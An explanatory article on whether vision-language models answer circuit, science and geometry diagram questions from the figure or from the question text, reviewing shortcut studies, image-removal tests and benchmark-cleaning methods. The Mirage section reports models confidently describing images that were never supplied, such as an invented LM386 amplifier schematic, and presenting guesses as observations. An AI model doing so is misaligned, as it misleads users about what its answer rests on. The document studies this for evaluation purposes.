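# Do vision-language models answer diagram questions from the image or from the text?

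## What it means to answer from a diagram

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to explain photographs, scanned pages, charts and technical drawings. Many of these models score well on questions about circuits, flowcharts and science diagrams. A correct answer may come from the diagram, but it may also come from the wording of the question, the answer options, or facts and exercises in the model's training data, and the answer looks the same in each case. Telling these sources apart requires some understanding of how a model processes an image and what a diagram contains that a photograph does not.

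### From pixels to text

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector, a list of fixed length that the rest of the network can process. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models, then updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches. The vector for a patch that shows the end of a wire can then include some information about where the wire goes.

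The joining step can be very simple. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family, a small network compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). That token has the same length as the language model's word vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarizes the same design in the older Qwen2.5-VL, in which the patch vectors go into the language model's context alongside the vectors for the question.

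From there the language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If v stands for the visual tokens, q for the question and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the model assigns an answer the probability

P(a₁ … aₙ | v, q) = ∏ P(aᵢ | v, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁).

This formula doesn't require the model to give v any weight. If q alone makes one answer very likely, training can produce a network that gets the answer right but hardly depends on v, and this causes most of the trouble with diagram questions.

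Vision-language models differ in how they process an image. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) introduces a 12-billion-parameter model with no visual encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns each raw patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a vector, and the language model's own layers relate the patches to one another. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a drawing of 1024 by 1024 pixels yields 1,024 of them. At the "high" detail setting the limit is 2,500 patches, and the system shrinks a drawing of 2048 by 2048 pixels to 1600 by 1600 before the model receives it. A junction dot in a dense schematic may cover only a few pixels even before the drawing is shrunk. Another setting keeps the original size. OpenAI also warns that its models may struggle where lines vary between solid, dashed and dotted, and on tasks that need precise location. Engineers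 rely on both line style and location. Some models, such as those in *VisualNeedle* (2026), can call a cropping tool while answering and receive part of the image again.

### What lines and arrows carry

People draw diagrams to convey information, so they leave out most of what fills a photograph, such as background clutter, texture and shading (Kembhavi, Salvato and colleagues, *A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images*, 2016). What remains follows conventions that a reader has to learn. An arrow usually stands for eating in a food chain and for a change of phase in a water cycle, and it often stands for rotation in a drawing of the planets. Engineering drawings have further conventions. Those in the *Enginuity* dataset (2026) include leader lines, numbered callouts and parts tables that explain the numbers.

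*Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, 2024) defines a diagram as a graph G = {V, E}, where V is the set of entities and E is the set of relations between pairs of them. In a circuit, the components are the entities and the connections are the relations. Entity questions are about which elements a diagram contains, and relation questions are about how those elements are connected. A diagram's topology is the full set of connections and their directions, regardless of where the elements are on the page.

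Erasing a few pixels from a schematic can change its topology by removing the only link between the battery and the rest of the circuit. A photograph of a dog would still show a dog after the same loss. A missing link can also change conclusions about parts of a diagram that it didn't directly connect. In a food web where foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat plants, a loss of plants hurts the foxes. Without the arrow between plants and rabbits, the drawing no longer supports that conclusion.

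### One circuit, two answers

Take a 12-volt battery, a 4-ohm resistor and an 8-ohm resistor. What current flows through the 4-ohm resistor?

In series, the battery and both resistors form a single loop, so the same current passes through all of them. Ohm's law gives 12 / (4 + 8) = 1 ampere. In parallel, each resistor has its own path across the battery, so the 4-ohm resistor gets the full 12 volts and carries 12 / 4 = 3 amperes, regardless of the other resistor. The two circuits have the same components with the same values and differ only in how the components are connected.

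How much of this a test-taker must get from the figure depends on the wording.

| Wording of the question | In the text | Left to the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "A 12 V battery drives a 4-ohm and an 8-ohm resistor in series. What current flows through the 4-ohm resistor?" | Values and connection | Nothing |
| "A 12 V battery drives a 4-ohm and an 8-ohm resistor, as in the figure. What current flows through the 4-ohm resistor?" | Values | Connection |
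| "What current flows through R1?" | Neither | Values and connection |

The first wording can be answered from the text alone, so a correct answer shows that the model can do the arithmetic but not that it can read the diagram.

Suppose a question about a circuit diagram offers the options 1, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 amperes. The chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25%. But a model that can apply Ohm's law can narrow the options to 1 and 3 without the figure, and a guess between those two is right half the time. If 70% of the drawings in a benchmark are series circuits, for which the answer is 1 ampere, a model that always gives that answer scores 70%. A score well above the chance level is therefore weak evidence that a model read the diagram. A better baseline is image-free accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right without the figure.

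The third wording, in which R1 is the drawing's label for the 4-ohm resistor, requires the most information from the figure, but its results are harder to interpret. A model may fail because it missed a junction or because it misread a 4 as a 9. It may also read all the labels correctly, ignore the wires, and guess between the same two answers as before. The second wording is therefore a better test of whether a model reads topology in particular.

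If the question stays the same but the circuit is redrawn in parallel instead of in series, the correct answer under the second and third wordings changes from 1 ampere to 3. A model that still answers 1 ampere was not using the connections, even though it was right about the first drawing. It helps to score the two drawings as a pair, because a model that always gives the same answer gets 50% of the individual drawings right but none of the pairs, while one that guesses at random between 1 and 3 gets a quarter of the pairs. As a control, the 8-ohm resistor can be moved to another side of the page without changing the connections, which should leave the answer unchanged. The redrawing test doesn't work under the first wording, because a parallel drawing would contradict the text.

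### Needing the figure and using the figure

Visual dependence and visual grounding are easy to confuse. A test item has visual dependence if no one can answer it reliably without its figure. Visual grounding describes a particular answer from a particular model, and means that the model produced that answer from what the figure shows.

Visual dependence and visual grounding can each occur without the other. The second wording of the circuit question has visual dependence, but a model can still guess 1 ampere correctly, and that answer would have no visual grounding. With the first wording, a model might follow the wires even though the text is enough to answer the question.

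Researchers check the two properties by different means. For *DISSECT* (2026), a benchmark of secondary-school science questions, annotators went through the items by hand and removed those that a person could solve from the text. That is a check on visual dependence, and no model takes part in it. *To See or To Please* (2026) has a measure for the other side, the "Visual Necessity Score". It compares the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens with the image and without it:

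VNS = D_KL( P(· | image, question) ‖ P(· | no image, question) ).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In practice, the score is the average divergence over the 30% of token positions where it is largest. On an item that needs its figure, a score near zero rules out visual grounding. A high score doesn't establish grounding, because the image can change the output without the model using the relevant details. For example, a model that answers "1 ampere" to any picture resembling a circuit, and declines to answer when there is no picture, would score high without tracing the circuit.

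A model can also rely on a figure that doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) reports experiments on InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model. Masking the part of an image that mattered to the question lowered the model's confidence far more than masking a random part of the same size, so the model did respond to the relevant evidence. But the size of this effect was almost useless for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It scored between 0.48 and 0.53 across five kinds of altered item, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Similarly, if a circuit diagram gave no battery voltage, a model could trace every wire correctly and still have no basis for a number.

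Researchers have not settled on terms for these ideas. The title of that last work uses "visual dependence" for a model's reliance on the image, which is closer to grounding. In computer vision, "visual grounding" also means the separate task of locating an object in an image from a description.

### Four shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without using the figure's content. In *Chimera*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) distinguish three shortcuts for diagram questions, and the circuit example is a fourth.

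The most familiar shortcut uses the wording of the question and the options. Chi and colleagues call it the Clever-Hans shortcut, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to cues from its questioner. The options above contain such a cue. In the parallel circuit, 1.5 amperes is the current through the 8-ohm resistor and 4.5 amperes is the total from the battery. Both are mistakes a student would make with a parallel circuit, so a test-writer who wanted plausible wrong answers would choose them. Three of the four options therefore point to a parallel circuit, even without the drawing.

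A model can also answer from recalled knowledge. Hou and colleagues give "Which is not the predator of Krill?" as an example of a food-web question that draws on background knowledge. A model that knows enough marine biology may answer it without reading the arrows. Likewise, a model can probably guess the answer to a question about two lamps in a house, because electricians wire household lamps in parallel. A model may also use part of the image, reading the names of the animals from the diagram and supplying the relations between them from memory.

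The text may also repeat the figure's content, as in the first wording of the circuit question. A caption or accompanying passage can have the same effect. Unlike with recalled knowledge, the model need not already know anything about the particular case, because the prompt contains all the facts.

Finally, a model may have memorised the image or the whole item. If a circuit from a popular textbook appears many times in the training data, often with its solution nearby, the model can retrieve the answer "3 amperes" just by recognising the picture. Chi and colleagues' term "visual-memorization shortcut" covers memorised images. Models can also memorise whole items when benchmark questions are published with their answers.

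Withholding the figure exposes shortcuts that rely on cues in the options, facts repeated in the text, or knowledge that the question alone can trigger. It does not expose a model that has memorised the picture or that recalls relations after reading the labels, because both shortcuts require the image. Redrawing the connections while leaving the question unchanged can catch these too, since the remembered answer will no longer be correct.

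### Where the problem came from

This worry predates today's models and began with questions about photographs. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed visual question answering as a task in *VQA* and released about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a system could answer many of those questions without the image. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about clock towers when the picture showed one. Researchers call such regularities language priors.

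Goyal and colleagues saw that balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not help, because "yes" and "no" could be equally common overall while each remained predictable from the first few words of the question. For the image to matter, the answer given the question, P(A | Q), must be uncertain. So for each question they looked for a second, similar photograph with a different answer. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this for yes/no questions about clipart scenes. It was not always possible with photographs, since a banana that is not yellow, for example, is hard to find. Workers choosing from 24 similar images found no suitable match for 22% of the questions.

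On the balanced data, the accuracy of a model given only the question fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and that of the strongest model given the image fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Paired scores were lower, and one well-known model of the time, trained on the original data, answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs. Redrawing a circuit while keeping the question the same applies this test to diagrams, with the advantage that nearly any circuit can be redrawn so that the answer changes.

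Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, re-sorted the existing questions so that the common answers in training were no longer the common answers in the test. For example, "white" might be the most common answer to colour questions in training, and "black" in the test. The question-only model's accuracy dropped from 48.23% to 20.16%, and the best image-based model's from 60.97% to 34.39%. This is strong evidence that the models of 2017 relied on priors they had learned from the dataset itself. Re-sorting one dataset would be a weaker remedy now, because a current model's expectations come from an enormous body of other text.

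In 2016, Kembhavi and colleagues released AI2D, a large question-answering dataset for diagrams. They searched Google Images for terms from the chapter titles of science textbooks for grades 1 to 6, then had crowd workers annotate the results and write more than 15,000 four-option questions. According to *AI2D-RST* (2019), a re-annotation, the original collection contains 4,903 diagrams, with about 118,000 elements and 53,000 relationships between them. A standard visual question answering model trained on AI2D reached 32.90% accuracy, compared with 25% for chance. Kembhavi and colleagues' own system, which used a graph of each diagram's elements and relationships, reached 38.47%.

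Ten years later, *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on AI2D questions without the diagrams, and the models averaged 66.7%. The paper attributes such results to world knowledge and to questions whose phrasing or options give away the answer. The models may also have memorised some items, since AI2D has been public for a decade.

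## Tests that take the image away

Image-free accuracy, such as the 66.7% on AI2D, depends heavily on how the tester removes the image. The tester can send a blank picture or no picture, may or may not tell the model that the picture is missing, and can require the model to choose an option or let it decline. Depending on these choices, models either refuse almost every question or keep most of the score they had with the image.

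### Wikipedia diagrams and a blank image

Chi and colleagues built their test suite, Chimera, from images on English Wikipedia pages because models have probably trained on Wikipedia, which makes shortcuts likely to appear. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, described each diagram, broke its content into triples (two entities and the relation between them) and wrote four questions with four options each. The questions cover the diagram's entities, relations, related background knowledge, and reasoning. The suite has 7,500 diagrams, 1,500 of them for testing. Bar charts, line graphs, pie charts and maps make up 600 of the test diagrams, so a substantial part of Chimera has little to do with topology.

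The researchers tested 15 open models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. They gave each model the content in three forms: the original diagram, a plain graph drawn from the triples, and the triples written out as sentences. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Form of the content | Entities | Relations | Background knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 85.7 |
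| Graph drawn from triples | 76.1 | 84.2 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Sentences | 89.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.1 |

Chi and colleagues use these scores and a further test with blank images to estimate how many points three shortcuts contribute: about 2 from memorised images, 5 from recalled knowledge and 15 from cues in the wording.

The 2 points are the average advantage of the original diagrams over the redrawn graphs. The redrawn graphs are cleaner and should be easier to read, so the researchers infer that the models recognise some originals from training. A 2-point difference is weak evidence for that. A model may have had more training on bar charts than on graphs of triples, without having memorised any particular chart. The triples also lose some content, as four annotators found missing or flawed triples in 14% to 29% of the 300 diagrams they checked. The advantage also varies between models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B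 did better on the redrawn graphs in all four tasks. BLIP-3 has exactly the same four scores for both forms, which is so unlikely over 1,500 diagrams that it suggests a mistake in the test or the table.

The 5 points for recalled knowledge come from comparing tasks. Recognising an entity should be easier than reasoning about it, yet the models did worst on entity questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models answer the other questions partly from memory. But before the tests, they discarded any diagram whose entity question Gemini could answer without the diagram, and they did not apply this rule to the other three questions. This filter may explain some of the gap, because it removed easily guessed entity questions but left easily guessed questions of the other types.

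The tasks may also differ in difficulty. An entity question can ask for the exact colour of one line in a crowded graph, while a relation question may only ask whether a quantity rises. With original diagrams, the models did 5.8 points worse on entity questions than on the average of the other tasks. With sentences, where there was no picture to misread, they still did 2 points worse, which gives some idea of how much the difference in difficulty matters.

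Chi and colleagues contradict themselves on whether larger models rely more on recalled knowledge. They report that the gap in scores between entity questions and other questions shrinks in larger Qwen models, and infer that these models rely less on recalled knowledge. They then write that this reliance tends to be more pronounced in larger models. Their Qwen scores support neither claim, because the gap doesn't consistently shrink or grow with model size. It is 1.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 0.7 at 7 billion, 1.6 at 32 billion and 0.9 at 72 billion.

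The estimate of 15 points has better support because the researchers replaced the diagram with a blank image. They asked only the entity questions, for which background knowledge should help least. The 15 points are apparently the average margin above the chance level of 25%. Some models did about as well without the diagram as with it.

These questions had already passed the filter. Gemini had tried each one twice without the diagram, with the options in a different order, and the researchers discarded a diagram only if Gemini was right both times. Suppose the wording of a question narrows four options to two. A model guessing between those two would be right both times only a quarter of the time, so three quarters of such questions would pass the filter, and other models could score 50% on them without the diagram. A benchmark with no filter would probably show an effect larger than 15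 points.

It is less clear that the effect comes from cues in the wording. Chi and colleagues give the example of a question about which colour represents the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, a LLaMA model with 90 billion parameters correctly chose teal, and its stated reasoning was that ITV4 would have a distinctive colour. But a random guess among the four colours would be right a quarter of the time, so the example is weak evidence of cues. A model could also have memorised something from the Wikipedia article, and a test with a blank image cannot distinguish that from the use of a clue in the options.

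### Describing images that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures without including the pictures or mentioning that they were missing. Their Phantom-0 set has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories. One asks what the circuit in "this schematic" mainly does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a low reasoning setting, replied that it was a low-power audio amplifier built around a chip labelled LM386, with a speaker and a volume control. Many hobby circuits use that chip, so this is a fair guess at what a schematic might contain, but the model presented it as something it had read off the drawing.

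The researchers call a description of a non-existent image a mirage if it shows no sign of doubt. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5 itself, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached 90% to 100%. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, for 14 models on 19,004 samples.

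A mirage rate shows how readily a model reports that it has no picture. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the Phantom-0 questions have no correct answers. When asked to identify the tissue on an absent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The rate also depends on the software around the model. Asadi and colleagues found that models reported the missing image more often in ordinary chat applications than through the programming interfaces, but this advantage disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment.

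The researchers measured the accuracy of four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six existing benchmarks. They ran each benchmark normally and then again with the same prompts but no images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with images and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

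Very little of this evidence concerns diagrams. Three of the six benchmarks are medical or biological, covering radiology, microscopy and medical examination questions, and two consist of questions about videos. The sixth, MMMU-Pro, has university-level questions from 30 subjects and many kinds of image. Across ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), access to the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. A score for chest X-rays is therefore a poor guide to circuits. EEE-Bench, a set of electrical-engineering problems, provides a separate text-only baseline for those.

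One of the medical experiments shows how much a model can learn about a benchmark's answers from a large set of its questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The old photograph benchmarks had the same weakness. But a model gets this advantage from training on questions like those in the test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can score well on the benchmark without the images, and much less about how an ordinary model answers its questions.

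### Asking the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower with the guessing instruction on all three benchmarks they tried: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medical examinations) and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower with the instruction in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

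Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model assumes an image exists, it constructs a plausible one and so draws on associations that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They call this account of the mechanism inferential. It may be right, but the experiment only varied the prompt. The guessing instruction also told the model to use its knowledge and to write down a reason for its choice, and either request could have changed how it approached the question.

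Whatever the mechanism, a designer who relies on the guessing instruction may underestimate accuracy without images and keep questions that a model can answer without the picture. Accuracy also depends on the rest of the prompt. Just naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, possibly because the model had learned the questions' usual patterns, or some of the questions themselves, in training.

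### Subtracting chance

The mirage score divides a model's raw accuracy without the image by its raw accuracy with it, and both include lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, like the radiology set that Asadi and colleagues used, a model that guesses at random without the image would score about 50%. If it scored 75% with the image, its mirage score would be 50/75, or 67%. It would seem to keep two thirds of its ability without the image, even though it was only guessing.

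The remedy is to subtract the chance level c from both accuracies before dividing:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

The questions in MedXpertQA-MM have five options, so chance accuracy, c, is 20%. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions (43.85%) correctly without images, compared with 65.5% with images. The mirage score is 43.85 / 65.5 = 0.67. After subtracting chance from both accuracies, it is 23.85 / 45.5 = 0.52. The same calculation for the two Gemini models gives the following.

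| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The corrected accuracy, (A − c) / (1 − c), can be read as the share of questions that a model with accuracy A answers correctly without guessing, if it picks an option at random on the rest. For GPT-5.1, this share is 30% without images and 57% with them. These figures are rough because real models can also rule out some options and guess among the others, and because refusals count as errors. They are still a fairer summary than the raw ratio. About half of GPT-5.1's performance above chance on this benchmark did not require the images, compared with less than a third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

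The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues state that, on every benchmark, every model scored more points without images than it gained when images were added. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

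Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for removing questions that don't need their images. The tester runs every model under comparison without images and removes any question that at least one model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images.

When the candidate models were GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark it was applied to. It removed 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM, leaving 514 of 2,000 questions.

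The 74.3% of questions that B-Clean removes may include some that need their images, because one correct answer is enough to remove a question and a model can get there by luck. Suppose every question in a benchmark has five options and can't be answered without the image. A random guesser misses each question with probability 4/5, and three independent guessers all miss it with probability (4/5)³, which is 0.512. B-Clean would therefore remove 49% of the benchmark, even though every question needs its image. With ten guessers it would remove 89%, and the share keeps rising with each model added to the comparison.

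The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many questions in MedXpertQA-MM were sound, meaning that none of the three models had a better method than guessing. If the models guessed independently, the 514 surviving questions are 51.2% of the sound ones, so there were about 1,000 sound questions, or half the benchmark. If the models always made the same guess, 80% of the sound questions would survive, so there were about 640. If the models declined whenever they had nothing to go on, no sound question was lost, so there were only 514. Between a quarter and a half of the questions were therefore probably sound. That is still a poor result for a benchmark of visual understanding, but most of this range is much better than B-Clean's figure.

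Part of the drop in scores on the remaining questions comes from how those questions were selected. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% that random guessing would give on five options. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the images, so a model that ignored images and always repeated its first answer would score zero. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the model completely failed to use the images. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute and use them only to compare the candidate models. After cleaning, the models ranked differently on two of the three benchmarks.

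Yuan and colleagues avoid most of the problem of lucky guesses by asking each question many times. For MMGist, they audited 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including AI2D. Five small models from different companies answered each item eight times without the image, giving 40 answers per item. They removed an item if more than half of these answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. A model may well repeat the same guess all eight times, but at least three of the five models would still have to guess correctly for the item to be removed. The chance of that is about 10% for a four-option question. With three models guessing, B-Clean would remove 58% of such questions.

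The audit removed 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the total. Without images, the five models averaged 51.2% on MMMU, the university-level benchmark from which MMMU-Pro derives, and 66.7% on AI2D, the highest of all the benchmarks. Neither figure is corrected for guessing. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random among AI2D's four options, they knew the answers to about 56% of its questions without seeing a diagram.

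A threshold of 50% lets through questions that a model can partly answer without the image. On the four-option circuit question, for example, models that applied Ohm's law and then guessed would be right about half the time, which puts the question at the threshold.

Removing weak items can change scores a lot while barely changing rankings. Yuan and colleagues also removed questions that nearly every model could answer and questions with faulty answer keys. Across 27 models, the average score with images then fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.98. A benchmark full of shortcuts can apparently still rank models by overall ability, though its scores are a worse measure of how well any of them reads an image.

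### When the model may decline

A vision-language model can also say that the figure is missing. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan tested this with middle-school mathematics, where many of the figures are graphs and geometric diagrams. They selected 376 problems that cannot be solved from the text alone. Six models from OpenAI and xAI attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times without it.

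Without the figure, the models declined in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts and gave a correct answer in at most 2.7%. Asadi and colleagues found almost the opposite, but the two tests asked for very different things. In the mathematics study, the model had to state in every reply whether the problem was solvable, and if it lacked information, it had to refuse and list what was missing. The benchmark prompts in the medical study mostly offered options, required the model to select one, and referred to an image as though it were there. A lucky guess was also much less likely in the mathematics study, because the answers were numbers or expressions with no options to choose from.

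Croteau and Heffernan reviewed every problem that a model had solved without its figure. They removed six from the set because the text was sufficient, and kept 14 others where the model had needed to assume something about the figure. A second person independently labelled 153 problems and agreed with the first labeller on whether the figure was required for 88.2% of them.

In one of the rare wrong answers, OpenAI's o3 guessed incorrectly what the missing figure showed. The text describes a wire bent around an 8 by 10 inch rectangle to make a picture frame and asks for the perimeter of the wire. o3 added the sides of the rectangle and answered 36 inches. In the figure, the wire forms a row of semicircular bumps along each side, and the correct answer is 62.8 inches.

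Willingness to decline to answer is useful in a tutoring program, but it is separate from the ability to read a figure well. With the figures restored, the models solved only 34.0% to 57.7% of the problems in at least two of three attempts, and they still declined in 6.7% to 31.7% of attempts.

### Blurring only the relevant part

Removing the whole image is a crude intervention, since the absence of a picture may itself change how a model behaves. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurs only the region that the question is about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", a program picks out the word "spoon", an object detector finds the matching region, and a third program traces its outline. The model then answers the question with the original picture and with the blurred one.

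Zhang's "Visual Sensitivity Index" measures how far the blur shifts the model's probabilities for its next token, using the same divergence as the Visual Necessity Score. A value below 0.05 means the blur made almost no difference. Across six open models and three visual perception benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions fell below that value. Zhang calls this the visual insensitivity gap.

The models respond to large changes. When Zhang tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions, 41.5% fell below 0.05 with the relevant region blurred, but only 6% did with the whole image blurred. The figure was 42% when he covered the region completely, so weak blurring doesn't seem to explain the 41.5%.

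Perhaps the models ignore the evidence in some cases. But a model may infer a spoon from a bowl of soup beside it, and then it is using a part of the image that Zhang didn't blur. The test also has a problem with absent objects. One of the benchmarks, POPE, consists of questions about whether an object is present, and the right answer to many of them is no. The detector still returned a region for more than 97% of POPE's questions. When the object was absent, the blur must have fallen on something else, so the model had no reason to change its answer.

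Models usually still answered correctly when sensitivity was low. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the least sensitive fifth and none in the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark, MMVP, the pattern was reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. The same questions tended to have low sensitivity in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, which suggests that the index partly measures how the questions are built.

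Zhang argues that the models receive the visual information but don't use it. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each model's visual encoder. On 83 pictures where blurring had little effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes distinguished blurred versions from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This shows that the encoder's output reflects whether a picture is blurred, but not that it contains the details that blurring hides, which the model needs to answer.

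The method is hard to apply to diagrams. On HallusionBench, which includes charts and diagrams, the detector found no region for about 19% of the questions, and most of these failures were on chart questions. For MMStar, whose questions often come with diagrams and charts, Zhang blurred the whole image instead of a region. On its mathematics and science questions, low sensitivity predicted errors well for the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with scores of 0.85 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But those scores are based on only 34 and 46 questions, and the other five models scored between 0.29 and 0.67.

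Even a perfect detector wouldn't solve the difficulty with circuits. For the question "What current flows through R1?", it would presumably blur R1 and its label, but the answer also depends on every wire that puts R1 in series or in parallel with the rest of the circuit, and those wires may run across the whole page.

### Right with the image and right without it

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, then the question can be answered from the text, at least by that model, unless the model guessed luckily. The result does not show that the model ignores the image when it has one. A model that can solve a circuit problem from its text might still use the drawing when it is provided, or might not, and its accuracy without the image would be the same either way.

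Overall scores with and without images give only a rough idea of how many questions a model gets right only with the image. GPT-5.1 answered 43.85% of MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them. If it got all of the first group right again with images, then it got 21.65% of the questions right only with the image. But it may have got some questions right without the image and wrong with it, and the two scores allow the share it got right only with the image to be as high as 56%.

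Comparing the answers question by question would narrow that range, but it would not show how the model reached its answer on a question it got right both with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats such comparisons as a proxy, because the output alone cannot reveal a mirage when the image is present.

Even when a question requires its figure, a correct answer does not establish that the model relied on the figure. Croteau and Heffernan read the written steps of one correct solution to each of 68 problems. At least one of three reasoning models had solved each problem, and three other models had never solved any of them. In 15 of the 68 solutions, the model misread the figure but still reached the correct answer.

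## Tests that move information between the question and the figure

A tester can also leave the figure in place and change how much of the problem the text states. The three wordings of the circuit question do this, each requiring the model to get more from the drawing than the last. If a model solves the problem when the text states the connection but not when only the drawing shows it, the model can do the arithmetic, so its failure has something to do with the drawing. It may have misread the wires, the print may have been too small, or it may rely on text even when it can read the drawing.

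### Six versions of a geometry problem

*MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to 2,612 high-school problems on geometry and functions. A geometry problem could, for example, have a triangle ABC with point D on side AB, point E on side AC, and DE parallel to BC. If AD is 2, AB is 6 and BC is 9, how long is DE? The small triangle is a scaled copy of the large one, so DE is 9 × 2/6 = 3.

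Zhang and colleagues would call the position of D and E "descriptive information", because anyone can see it in the drawing at a glance. The parallel lines are an "implicit property", a relation that takes a closer look. The three lengths are "essential conditions". Annotators produced six versions of each problem by moving these facts around:

- The text-dominant version has all the facts in the text, along with the drawing.
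- The text-only version has the same text and no drawing.
- The text-lite version has the drawing but leaves out the description of where D and E are.
- The vision-intensive version also leaves out that DE is parallel to BC.
- The vision-dominant version puts the parallel lines back in the text and moves the lengths to labels on the drawing.
- The vision-only version puts everything in the image, including the question.

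The researchers tested models on 788 of the problems. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of OpenAI's GPT-4V, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and ten college students. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 12.4%.

| Version | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 54.7 | 30.7 | 71.2 |
| Text-only | 48.7 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| Text-lite | 41.4 | 26.1 | 70.9 |
| Vision-intensive | 34.9 | 24.1 | 61.4 |
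| Vision-dominant | 34.4 | 24.1 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | 31.6 | 21.4 | 66.7 |

These models are long out of date, but the comparison with people is still instructive. GPT-4V lost 6.0 points when it lost the drawing and 13.3 when it lost the description of the drawing. The students lost 29.5 points without the drawing and almost nothing without the description. GPT-4V was apparently getting from the text what the students got from the figure. (The student scores may contain an error, since the average printed beside them is 64.9% and the five versions with a drawing average 67.7%.)

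MathVerse is best known for the result that some models scored higher without the drawing. Qwen-VL-Max gained 5.1 points and InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, gained 5.6 on a score that gives 70% of its weight to the intermediate steps, as graded by GPT-4V. Their plain accuracy fell without the drawing, from 30.7% to 28.9% for Qwen-VL-Max and from 22.3% to 16.5% for InternLM-XComposer2. The two measures may differ because a model without the drawing writes fewer statements about it, and so has fewer to get wrong.

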